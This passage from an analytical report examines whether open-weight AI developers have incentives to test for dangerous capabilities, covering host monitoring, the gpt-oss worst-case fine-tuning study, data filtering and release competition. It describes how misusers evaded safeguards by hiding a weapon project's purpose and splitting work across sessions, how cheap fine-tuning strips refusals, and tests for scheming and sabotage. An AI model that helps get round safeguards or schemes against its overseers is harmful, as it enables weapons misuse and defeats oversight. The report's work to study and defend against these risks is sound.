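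The three-week delay probably also cost OpenAI little revenue, because it sells access to its hosted models. A company that releases the weights of all its models would have more to lose from the same delay. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss and presented no comparable evaluations. The two companies may have run tests without publishing the results. But their releases were as irreversible as OpenAI's, so irreversibility alone evidently does not make a developer show that it has tested.

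### What a host learns from its users

A host sees requests as they arrive and the accounts that send them. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company's investigators look into suspicious activity on its Claude models and work out what the person was doing and, where the evidence allows, who it was. They ban the accounts, use their findings to improve the filters and policies, and share some of those findings with governments and other companies.

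Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In one, a cell in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group ran several instances of the model at once, with one writing code, another doing research and another checking the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but some got through because the group hid the purpose of the software and split the work across sessions. The group test-fired a guided rocket, and the test appears to have failed, since within hours the group asked Claude what had gone wrong.

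Anthropic therefore learned which requests its filters had missed, how the group had evaded them and how far the group had got with the weapon. It banned the accounts and passed information to public and private partners. It has also launched new classifiers, programs that screen traffic, to detect and block work on weapons and high-yield explosives. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers, the model's developer would have learned none of this and could not have restricted the group's use of it.

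Tse and colleagues identify three controls that depend on users reaching the model through the developer. These are checks on who the users are, restrictions on API inputs and outputs, and oversight of where and how people deploy the model. All three fail once the weights are public. Tse and colleagues build on a more general framework that prescribes these as the main controls for models in the yellow zone. An open-weight developer with such a model therefore has to restrict access to the weights or rely on measures it took before release.

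Even a developer that hosts its own model has serious gaps in its monitoring. Anthropic reports that criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group used one stolen API key for about three weeks to attack further organisations. They broke into one software company and took data in bulk within hours, less time than most investigations take. Some misuse also looks innocent when each request is viewed separately. For example, a Russia-based buyer of military and civilian goods mostly asked Claude for quotations, supplier lists and tender documents.

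A host also sees only the part of an operation that runs on its own servers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and sometimes involves more than one AI model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. The Yemeni group had already built a simulation toolkit that worked offline without Claude, so Anthropic's ban ended its access to Claude but did not stop that part of its work.

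### Whether monitoring replaces testing

If a host can find problems after launch, it has less need to look for them beforehand. On this view, a developer that can't monitor its model after release should test it more before release. The GPT-4o episode fits this view, because OpenAI released a flawed update, learned of the flaw and reversed the update within the same month. More thorough testing would have spared some users harm, but OpenAI's own loss from testing less was limited because it could reverse the update.

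A host's monitoring works only when harm builds up slowly enough for the host to step in. The ShinyHunters cases show that for some cyberattacks, a few hours is too late. The tests at issue here mostly concern sudden harms like these, so monitoring is a poor replacement for testing.

The competing view is that monitoring and testing make each other more useful. Anthropic's account of biological misuse supports this. Tests showed that older models, including Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. Anthropic therefore gave those models less stringent safeguards, aimed mostly at stopping novices from recreating known bioweapons. The results did not stop any release, but they were useful because they determined what the filters had to catch. An open-weight developer with the same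 results would have had no filters of its own to adjust.

Developers can also learn from monitoring what to test. Anthropic says it has identified new categories of misuse since November 2025, including the development of software for conventional weapons. Alongside its report on these cases, it developed new evaluations of how well models can find people from fragments of information and engineer drones to strike moving targets. A developer that cannot see how its models are misused has to get such ideas from its own threat models or from what hosts choose to publish. Hosts publish a fair amount, so an open-weight developer can copy the tests, but it still gains less from running them.

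The substitute view predicts that open-weight developers will test more to make up for being unable to monitor their models after release, but what they publish shows little sign of this. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026 and found that one satisfied all four of the evaluation approaches it proposes, while most satisfied none. This doesn't prove the complement view either, because many of these developers are small and many of the models may have been too weak to need much testing. Anthropic and OpenAI both monitor and test heavily, as the complement view predicts, but they are also rich companies that worry about these risks, which could explain the testing.

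Losing the ability to monitor a model after release probably strengthens the incentive to test in some ways and weakens it in others, and the balance depends on the harm. For slow misuse, it gives a developer more reason to test, provided the developer bears enough of the harm to care. For sudden and severe misuse, a developer that hosts its model can best use a test to build filters and watch for particular requests. An open-weight developer cannot do that, so the only large decisions its test can inform are how to train the model and whether to release it. For most dangerous-capability tests, then, the loss of monitoring seems more likely to weaken the incentive than to strengthen it.

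### Harm that nobody traces back

Monitoring also lets developers trace harm to a particular model. Anthropic used account data and content flagged by its safeguards to link a user to the Chinese military's Academy of Military Sciences. The user was building software that ranked an opponent's air defences as targets, with a default scenario set in Taiwan, and was also running another model on an internal network. Anthropic knew about the other model only because the user had connected the software to that model while working with Claude. The developer of a model run privately like this would usually have no record of the work.

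Even when investigators recover a model from an attacker's computer, several people may have been involved between its release and the harm. One person can strip out the safeguards, another can merge the result with a different model, and a third can use it in an attack. Bengio and colleagues note that it is unclear who should be accountable when people modify open-weight models for harmful purposes. Investigators can sometimes link a harm to open-weight models as a class. For example, Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, but that finding does not show which developer's weights were used to make a particular image.

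An open-weight developer therefore bears a smaller share of the harm than a host in the same position. It faces fewer lawsuits it could lose, and it never has to publish an embarrassing report about its own users. It may also underestimate the danger. A developer that has released five models and heard of no attack may conclude that its models are harmless, though it probably wouldn't have heard of an attack if one had happened. If it relies on the lack of reports to decide whether the sixth model needs testing, it will tend to test too little.

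### Recovering some control

An open-weight developer can still watch what people do in public. Users upload modified versions of popular models to sites such as Hugging Face, and Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel counted hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the safeguards deliberately removed. The developer can examine these versions to learn which safeguards failed and how quickly, and can ask the site to remove the worst ones. Tse and colleagues suggest other indirect signals, such as abuse of comparable hosted models and warnings shared between companies. None of this shows what anyone does with a private copy, and what the developer learns mostly helps with its next model.

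Fingerprints in the weights could help investigators trace a model. A developer can train a model to give a distinctive response to a secret prompt, or add a recognisable pattern to its weights. Researchers can also compare two sets of weights to infer whether one descends from the other. Casper and colleagues find that these methods are still fragile. Common changes such as fine-tuning, merging and quantisation, which compresses a model by storing its weights less precisely, can make watermarks undetectable. Charting the ancestry of every model on a site like Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. Investigators also need access to the suspect model or its output, which a careful attacker won't give them.

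A reliable fingerprint would also make it easier to blame the developer, so the developers that most need the threat of blame have the least reason to add one. Casper and colleagues looked at the most downloaded 2025 model from each of the ten organisations with the most downloads. None of the technical reports or model cards mentioned a method for tracing the model or a staged release.

Staged release is more promising because it postpones the irreversible step. In July 2026 the American AI company Thinking Machines described a version of it in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. The developer first gives a limited group API access, then offers monitored general access and hosted fine-tuning, and finally releases the weights.

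Early access gives defenders time to find weaknesses and patch systems, and fine-tuning access lets them build tools that detect attacks. Vetted researchers can study the weights directly under controlled conditions. Monitored public access lets the developer see how people try to misuse the model before the controls are removed. Thinking Machines proposes that the developer move to the next stage only when the evidence supports it, and accepts that some models may never reach the final stage. It acknowledges that defenders need access to capable models to prepare for them, but that every extension of access also reaches more people who could misuse them.

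Staging gives a developer a cheaper response to a bad result than giving up the release. If the developer in the decision model could host a dangerous model instead of publishing it, it would earn 60 instead of 100, and the harm would fall from 1,000 to 100. With a 5% share of the harm, it would end up with 55 if it hosted and 50 if it published, so it would host and be better off by 5. Because the chance of a bad result is one in ten, the test is worth 0.5 to this developer, whereas it was worth nothing without the hosting option.

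All of this depends on the developer being willing to stop. Promising a release date for the weights in advance, as Moonshot did for Kimi K3, leaves little room for anything learned during the hosted stage to change the decision. Thinking Machines sets no date, but it has yet to say what evidence should justify the next stage, how to treat uncertainty, what should pause a release or how to measure whether defenders are ready. Without those criteria, a developer that wants to publish could decide at any point that it has seen enough. Thinking Machines also earns money from the intermediate stage because it sells a hosted fine-tuning service, Tinker, but for a company with no hosting business, that stage may be mostly a cost.

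Hosted fine-tuning comes closest to showing how people will use open weights. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer using it as a step towards release would typically not want to restrict the training data, because it wants to see realistic misuse. Users with bad intentions would then have little reason to disguise their data. The developer could still monitor them and revoke their access, but it would be accepting some misuse in exchange for the information. Casper and colleagues also discuss technical options between hosting and full release, such as keeping some of the model's layers on the developer's servers or releasing an encrypted model that accepts only inputs the developer has encrypted. The encryption methods so far work only on models with tens of millions of parameters, far fewer than a leading model has.

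Hosting a model before releasing its weights cannot replace testing the weights themselves. An attacker who knows the weights are coming can wait for them and avoid being monitored. Most users the developer observes in the meantime are using the model with its safeguards in place.

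## Safeguards that users can remove

Anyone with a model's weights can train away its refusals. This makes safeguard tests, which measure how often the released model refuses harmful requests and how easily people can trick it, much less useful to an open-weight developer. Capability tests measure what the model could do if it stopped refusing, so they become the developer's main evidence about what a hostile user could do. A developer who overlooks this difference might conclude that all testing is pointless.

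### How easily refusals come off

According to research reviewed in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), attackers can consistently undo existing defences within a few hundred steps of further training (small updates to the weights), and often far fewer. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Users can also weaken a model's refusals by accident when they adapt it for ordinary work. People have already published thousands of text models retrained specifically to disable the safeguards.

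OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss show that safeguards can hide a model's dangerous capabilities during testing. On a set of long questions about creating biological threats, the model as released scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI retrained it, it scored above the expert baseline of roughly 20%. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, by Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, reports the same kind of gap in the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. The gap widens as models get larger, so testing only the safeguarded version understates the danger most for the largest models.

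Open-weight release weakens the incentive to test safeguards. A developer gains less from learning that its model's refusals are weak if determined attackers will remove strong ones too, whereas a developer that hosts its model can fix its filters and expect the fix to last. Safeguard tests still have some use for open-weight models, because most people never modify the model they download, and refusals can protect a user in distress or deter casual misuse.

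### What OpenAI did with gpt-oss

The most detailed public capability test of an open-weight model is the gpt-oss study by Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined an attacker who had technical skill, good training infrastructure, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They then did what that attacker might do to gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models.

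The study covered biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, also tracks AI self-improvement, but Wallace and colleagues thought the model was too far from being dangerous in that area for some extra training to matter. OpenAI tested self-improvement without specialised retraining.

The researchers retrained the model with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a reward. Rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests brought refusals close to zero while preserving its general abilities. For biology, they also trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols with errors that another model had inserted for it to find. For cybersecurity, they used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver exploits a deliberately vulnerable program to recover a hidden piece of text. The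 model could browse the web during these challenges, except for sites that published solutions.

The comparison models were three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and o3, a hosted OpenAI model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help that lets them create known biological threats. For cybersecurity, o3 was the only comparison. The table shows the biology results on OpenAI's own tests.

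| Biology test | Expert baseline | Retrained gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions on creating biological threats | about 20% | above | below | no clear difference from any of the three |
| Hands-on knowledge that is hard to look up | 80% | below | one point above | comparable to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols (ProtocolQA) | 54% | below | below | slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
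| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | below | below | clearly above the others |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the retrained model performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

In cybersecurity, retraining made little difference. Any gain on professional-level challenges was small enough to be noise, and the retrained model scored 3 points below o3. The team also tested models on five emulated networks that require an attacker to chain several steps together, and no model completed any of them unaided. gpt-oss had never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach. In biology, by contrast, most of the improvement came from removing refusals and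 adding the browser.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach "High" in either domain.

Accounts differ on how far gpt-oss moved the open-weight frontier. Wallace and colleagues write that the release may add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), published with the weights, also concluded that the release would not significantly advance the frontier in biology. The reason given was that, on most tests, at least one existing open model came close to the retrained gpt-oss without being retrained itself. This is more reassuring than the study by Wallace and colleagues, which found that the retrained model was generally the most capable open-weight model. OpenAI later reworded the card to compare existing open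 models with gpt-oss as released. The new wording matches the study, but it does not cover the retrained model, and a serious attacker would modify the released one.

Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival models or give them the same tools, so the retrained gpt-oss would probably have had a smaller lead in an equal comparison. Its absolute scores, however, are a lower bound, because the training sets were small, the tools were basic, and nobody tried putting back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

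These results date from 2025, and models have improved greatly since. In April 2026, SecureBio tested pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which exceeded every expert score on SecureBio's fixed sets of biology questions. Open-weight models are only months behind hosted ones, so a similar study of a leading open-weight model today could well produce a bad result.

### METR's review of the method

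OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to examine its retraining method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account.

METR saw an early draft of the study, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts from tests of a retrained o4-mini, one of OpenAI's hosted models. It gave its advice before OpenAI ran the final experiments on gpt-oss. OpenAI accepted only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days and did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

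METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in published protocols. The hosted o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests but not on ProtocolQA, so the ProtocolQA result seemed likely to influence whether a model counted as "High".

In response, OpenAI corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overstated performance and reran every model on the corrected version. It also added protocols with inserted errors to the training data, to give the retrained model practice at the skill ProtocolQA measures. OpenAI made the study easier to interpret by stating its assumptions about the attacker, showing how scores changed when the model had more attempts, and reporting results for a version trained only to stop refusing. OpenAI counted nine of METR's recommendations as adopted, but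 METR's table adds up to eight.

OpenAI only partly met one urgent request, which was for clear criteria for "High". It first answered that it makes a holistic judgement. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not disclose them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders therefore can't tell which score, if any, would have changed the release decision.

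METR also said that OpenAI's threat model did not cover harmful use of a model that someone else had retrained for legitimate purposes. For example, a biology start-up could retrain gpt-oss heavily for research and publish its version, which someone with far fewer resources could then use for harm. This scenario is realistic because developers release open weights partly so that companies can build on them.

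### The tests of Inkling

In 2026, Thinking Machines ran a broader set of tests on its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. It tested internally what the models knew about weapons and hacking and whether they could use that knowledge. It also tried a wide range of harmful requests, including text, image and audio prompts in 17 languages.

Four outside organisations had early access to the models. Scale AI looked for behaviour that broke the company's rules for the models, and Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking. Apollo Research looked for behaviour that could lead to a loss of control, such as scheming and sabotage, and for signs that the models could detect when they were being tested.

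Thinking Machines then retrained both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated its tests on weapons and hacking. It reported that the retrained versions gave no new help and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. It therefore concluded that releasing the weights was unlikely to add material risk.

OpenAI's retraining was more demanding than Thinking Machines', because OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to be better at biology and hacking. Thinking Machines describes training its models only to stop refusing, so its result is weaker evidence of what a well-funded attacker could achieve. Its summary also omits scores and the names of the comparison models. But its testing covered more kinds of harm, and Apollo's work addressed a risk that OpenAI's retraining study left out. Scale AI and Handshake AI's work mainly concerns the models as shipped. It is useful for protecting ordinary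 users, while the retraining and FAR.AI's work provide better evidence about deliberate misuse.

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both ran an additional test because users can remove refusals. This is good evidence against the claim that removable safeguards make testing pointless. It is weaker evidence about developers in general, because Casper and colleagues knew of no frontier open-weight model besides gpt-oss whose developer had reported such a test when they published their review in March 2026. Both companies also got results that allowed them to release their models, so it is unknown how either would respond to a bad result.

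### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

A developer whose tests find a dangerous capability can delay the release, host the model without releasing its weights, or open access in stages. It could also try to change what the model knows. Refusal training mostly teaches a model not to use knowledge it still has, which is why a little more training can make the model use that knowledge again. If the model had never learned the material, an attacker would have to teach it.

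O'Brien and colleagues tested this by filtering the training data. They first searched every document for words associated with hazardous biology. More than 90% contained too few of these words to need a closer look. A small AI classifier could then screen the rest for documents to remove. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. For their strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search had flagged, about 8% of the main training set.

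Researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and one on the unfiltered data. They tested the models for hazardous knowledge using a public set of questions on related but fairly harmless biology. The filtered models did no better than chance on one version of the questions, and about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models with up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted for more than ten times as long as models with the best earlier defences. Training on unrelated text, as an ordinary user might do, did not restore the filtered-out knowledge either, though it quickly undid a rival defence applied after training.

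This is a large improvement on refusals, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and someone who can run it for that long could probably run it for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think data may be the bigger obstacle, since the question set and accompanying texts they used had cost more than $200,000 to produce. They don't know how much effort it would take to build a truly dangerous dataset, or how well it would work.

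Filtering also does not stop a model from using information that the user supplies. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. A second defence helped, but none of their models withstood further training combined with supplied text. An attacker who can find the right papers may therefore still get help understanding them.

It is also unclear whether the results carry over to the strongest models, which are hundreds of times larger and might work out some of the material filtered from their training data by reasoning. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Rathi and Radford found that filtering reduced the targeted ability more in larger models, which is encouraging, but their largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters.

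OpenAI had less encouraging results with gpt-oss. It filtered hazardous material out of the training data and roughly halved the amount of some other biology data. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. This is better evidence about halving the data, which leaves a model plenty to learn from, than about removing a subject altogether, though Casper and colleagues read it as a failure of filtering.

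Filtering training data suits some dangers better than others. Thinking Machines suggests that hazardous biology depends heavily on specific findings in particular documents, so a developer may be able to filter it out with little effect on ordinary use. Developers of open biology models already do this. Evo 2's training data, for example, leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. Hacking knowledge is harder to filter out because defenders need much of it too. Filtering also seems to work poorly against general tendencies, such as producing abusive text, which a model can pick up from many sources.

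Developers filter training data before the main training run but usually test the finished model. If the test finds dangerous knowledge, filtering it out may require retraining the model from scratch, and gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million processor-hours to train. Testing smaller or partly trained models would reveal some problems earlier.

Researchers are developing alternatives to filtering whole documents out of training data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes only fragments of text, because discarding whole documents also loses harmless material. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tries to confine dangerous knowledge to a particular set of parameters during training, so that the developer can delete them afterwards. This method also tolerates some labelling mistakes, which is useful because labelling data accurately on a large scale is expensive. If it works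 on large models, a developer that found a dangerous capability in testing could delete those parameters instead of repeating the whole training run.

### Tamper-resistant training in 2026

Another approach leaves the knowledge in the model and uses training to make it harder for an attacker to extract. Developers would find this convenient because they could apply it to a finished model after a bad test result, but so far it does not work well.

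Papers proposing these defences often report that they survive thousands of examples of hostile training. Casper and colleagues found that the best defences lasted only several hundred training steps when other researchers attacked them. Defences that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. *TamperBench* (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, and found that current defences largely fail. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that some defences built to resist retraining also fail against simpler attacks that involve no retraining, because the model still contains the harmful knowledge. It proposes an addition that makes both kinds of attack less successful.

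A developer could also overestimate how durable its safeguards are. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2025) shows that tests can easily make these safeguards look stronger than they are. A developer that wants to release its model could add a popular safeguard, test it against a weak attack, and use the result to justify release.

### Why a remedy makes a test worth more

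In the decision model, a test was worth nothing to the open-weight developer that bears 5% of the harm, because the developer would release even a dangerous model. Suppose it can now spend 10 to remove the dangerous knowledge, and that this prevents 60% of the harm. After a bad result, it would earn 100, spend 10 and bear 20 in harm, which leaves it with 70 instead of 50. Because the chance of a bad result is one in ten, the test is now worth 2.

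That value depends on the remedy lasting. If attackers could restore so much of the knowledge that the remedy prevented only 15% of the harm, the remedy would cost the developer 10 and save it only 7.5. The developer would then release the dangerous model unchanged, and the test would again be worth nothing. The same would happen if the remedy still prevented 60% of the harm but required a new training run, because the developer would spend 40 to save 30.

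A very cheap remedy can also reduce the value of testing, as it did for the host that could add safeguards without a test. If removing the knowledge cost 1, the developer would do it for every model, and a test would be worth only 0.9. Filtering on the scale that O'Brien and colleagues used may be close to this case, at least in computing costs. But the calculation assumes that the developer knows how well the remedy works. In practice, a developer that filters all its training data still needs a capability test to find out whether the filter worked.

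Developers have little commercial reason to create such remedies. Casper and colleagues write that private actors' incentives to develop robust safeguards for frontier open-weight models are "currently limited", and that researchers face a high risk of failure for little reward. A company that develops a better filter bears the whole cost, but most of the safety benefit goes to the public, and competitors can copy the method once it is known. The filtered model may also be less useful to biologists with legitimate questions. Casper and colleagues examined ten popular open-weight models from 2025. Six were released with at least a brief mention of curating data for safety, and none with a mention of tamper-resistant training.

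Much of the work on remedies has come from outside the companies that develop open-weight models. The filtering study's researchers were mainly from EleutherAI, a nonprofit, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Thinking Machines has announced grants for outside research that would strengthen defences. As long as remedies remain scarce, an open-weight developer that finds a dangerous capability in testing must choose mainly between restricting access, delaying release, and releasing the model anyway.

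## Competition among open-weight developers

A developer that gets a bad result on a dangerous-capability test has more to lose by delaying release if a rival is about to publish a similar model. How much more depends on why the developer gives its weights away, since downloads bring in no money.

### What companies gain by publishing weights

One motive for publishing a model is adoption. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) models a company that can either sell access to its model for immediate income or publish the model and let outsiders improve it. It finds that small companies with few products built on the model do better by selling access, while companies that already dominate those products gain little from outside help, so mainly companies in between publish. The outside work can be extensive. A revised version of *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) cites Hugging Face's count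 of more than 150,000 published variants of Alibaba's Qwen models by August 2026.

A developer that mainly wants adoption gains little from testing for dangerous capabilities. People who build on a model notice at once if it codes poorly, but few will ever read a biological-weapons evaluation. They would also notice if testing delayed the model's release. However, a company with thousands of products built on its models could lose a lot of goodwill if one of those models contributed to an attack.

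Companies also hope that openness will build loyalty, so that people who learn to use one of their models will stay for the next. Users that loyal would wait a few weeks for a company to test its next model. But *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* points out that publicly reusable resources can make it easier to switch to a competitor's model later, so openness may instead weaken loyalty.

Publishing can also win customers who care mostly about price, as *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) notes. The UK's AI Security Institute ran models through long simulated cyberattacks, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of one run at about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Low prices leave less money for testing. Where the licence allows it, any cloud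 company can also sell access to a published model without having paid to train or test it, so a developer that raises its prices to cover testing may lose customers. Not every open-weight developer competes on price. Moonshot priced Kimi K3 like a frontier model, and *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) finds that Kimi K3 offered no clear economic advantage after accounting for its speed and the amount of text it generated.

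Other companies publish weights to support a different business. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) contrasts OpenAI, whose business goal is to have the leading model, with Meta, for which AI may be a tool for other goals. A company like Meta can afford to test and may lose little from a delay. It can also stop publishing weights when openness no longer suits it. In 2026, Meta released Muse Spark only through its own applications and an API. A company that can switch this easily to hosting its models loses little by acting on a bad test result, which makes the test more useful.

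Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Beyond DeepSeek* that Chinese government support has played a substantial role in the success of the country's open-weight models, though it may not last. They also describe competitive pressure to release model weights. Baidu's chief executive had been one of China's strongest advocates of proprietary models, but the company released the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025.

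A government that wants its country's models used worldwide has reason to want them released quickly, which could discourage testing, but it could also make testing a condition of its support. Western governments have debated restricting Chinese models, partly because of cybersecurity concerns, so a Chinese developer that wants to keep foreign customers may benefit from having test results to show.

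### The cost of a few weeks

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best hosted ones by four months on average. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. To measure the gap on each day, Epoch AI scores models on an index that combines many benchmarks and finds the most recent date on which the best model then available was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model.

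That measure of the gap favors open-weight models, because one counts as having caught up if it wins in just 5% of simulated comparisons. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the gap grew to six months. The average difference in scores was 8 points. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress, which is closer to the stricter estimate. Even seven months may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and the leading hosts don't always release their best models.

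The gap in hacking ability is similar. AISI put it at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a gap of 6 to 7 months, based on Z.AI's GLM-5.3.

An open-weight developer's closest rival is usually another open-weight developer. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 on 27 January 2026, and Z.AI released GLM-5 fifteen days later. GLM-5 scored 146.6 on Epoch AI's index, slightly below Kimi K2.5's 148.2. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 on 22 June, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, and was already giving selected partners access to GLM-5.3 by mid-August. At that pace, a three-week delay like OpenAI's for gpt-oss would take up about 40% of the time before the next model.

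The delay leaves a model only slightly further behind the frontier, which moves by about 0.8 points in three weeks. By comparison, the uncertainty range around Kimi K2.5's score is more than nine points wide. The developer may still lose its place at the top of the rankings, along with some publicity and downloads, even if users could hardly tell its model from the one ranked above it.

Developers that host their models also race to release them. Epoch AI lists 5 February 2026 as the release date of both Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 came out a week apart in April. A large developer that hosts its models also has more revenue at stake each week than most open-weight developers do.

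But hosts have more ways to cope with a delay. A host can cut its price if a rival gets ahead, which a developer that gives its weights away cannot do. A host can also launch with strict filters and finish some of its testing afterwards. Many users keep paying several times the price of open models, and *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* takes this as evidence of substantial switching costs. Those customers are unlikely to leave over a delay of a few weeks. An open-weight developer can get some of the same protection by selling hosted access first and testing the weights before releasing them.

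Some developers that host their models instead of releasing the weights have slowed down. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that some American labs were slowing releases over security risks while Chinese labs forged ahead. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards. These companies have the most capable models and so the most to worry about, which could explain the difference even if openness has no effect.

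Suppose that in the decision model, testing delays any release, even after a good result, and the delay lowers the developer's payoff by 5. When each developer bears a fifth of the harm (*s* = 0.2), the test is worth 10 to the open-weight developer and 1.9 to the host. The host would release without testing, unless it could test after launch. The open-weight developer would still test, because it would go on to release in only nine cases out of ten, so its expected loss from the delay is 4.5. If a rival's imminent release made a delay lower the payoff by 12 instead of 5, the open-weight developer would skip the test too. At *s* = 0.05, it has no reason to test even without a rival.

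Open-weight developers as a group therefore don't clearly face more time pressure than hosts. The pressure is probably worst for a small company whose only business depends on having the best open-weight model.

### How small steps add up

Competition also affects which results a developer considers acceptable. A developer that reasons by marginal risk will publish a model if it adds little risk beyond that of models people can already download. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that people should assess the risks of openness this way. The reasoning is sensible for a single release, because withholding a model does little good when an equally dangerous one is freely available.

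When many developers apply the same rule in turn, the total risk can keep growing even though each of them follows it. As a hypothetical example, suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone uses an open-weight model to carry out a catastrophic attack. Five developers each agree to publish only if their model adds no more than one percentage point to the risk at the time. If each model adds 0.8 points, all five can publish, and the annual risk rises to 5%.

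| Release | Yearly risk before | Added by this release | Yearly risk after | Total added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.8 points | 1.8% | 0.8 points |
| 2 | 1.8% | 0.8 points | 2.6% | 1.6 points |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.8 points | 3.4% | 2.4 points |
| 4 | 3.4% | 0.8 points | 4.2% | 3.2 points |
| 5 | 4.2% | 0.8 points | 5.0% | 4.0 points |

Every release passes, but the risk ends up at five times its starting level. If the fifth model had been released first, it would have added four points and failed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases can compound into a substantial increase in total risk, even when the marginal risk of each release appears acceptable. Tse and colleagues repeat the warning and want developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend should change their release threshold.

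A ceiling on total risk would stop this. If the ceiling were 3%, the first two developers could publish and the third could not, although its model adds no more risk than either of theirs. Developers would then have a reason to publish before their rivals used up the allowance. Someone would also have to estimate the total risk from all developers' models and enforce the limit, which no single developer can do.

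Better defences can slow the increase. If defenders reduced the risk by half a point between releases, it would reach 3% after the fifth release instead of 5%. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which sets out a framework for judging marginal risk, tells evaluators to account for such improvements and notes that open models may contribute to them. Hugging Face, for instance, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The article also quotes Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities, who replies that hospitals, unlike ransomware gangs, cannot change tactics within a week.

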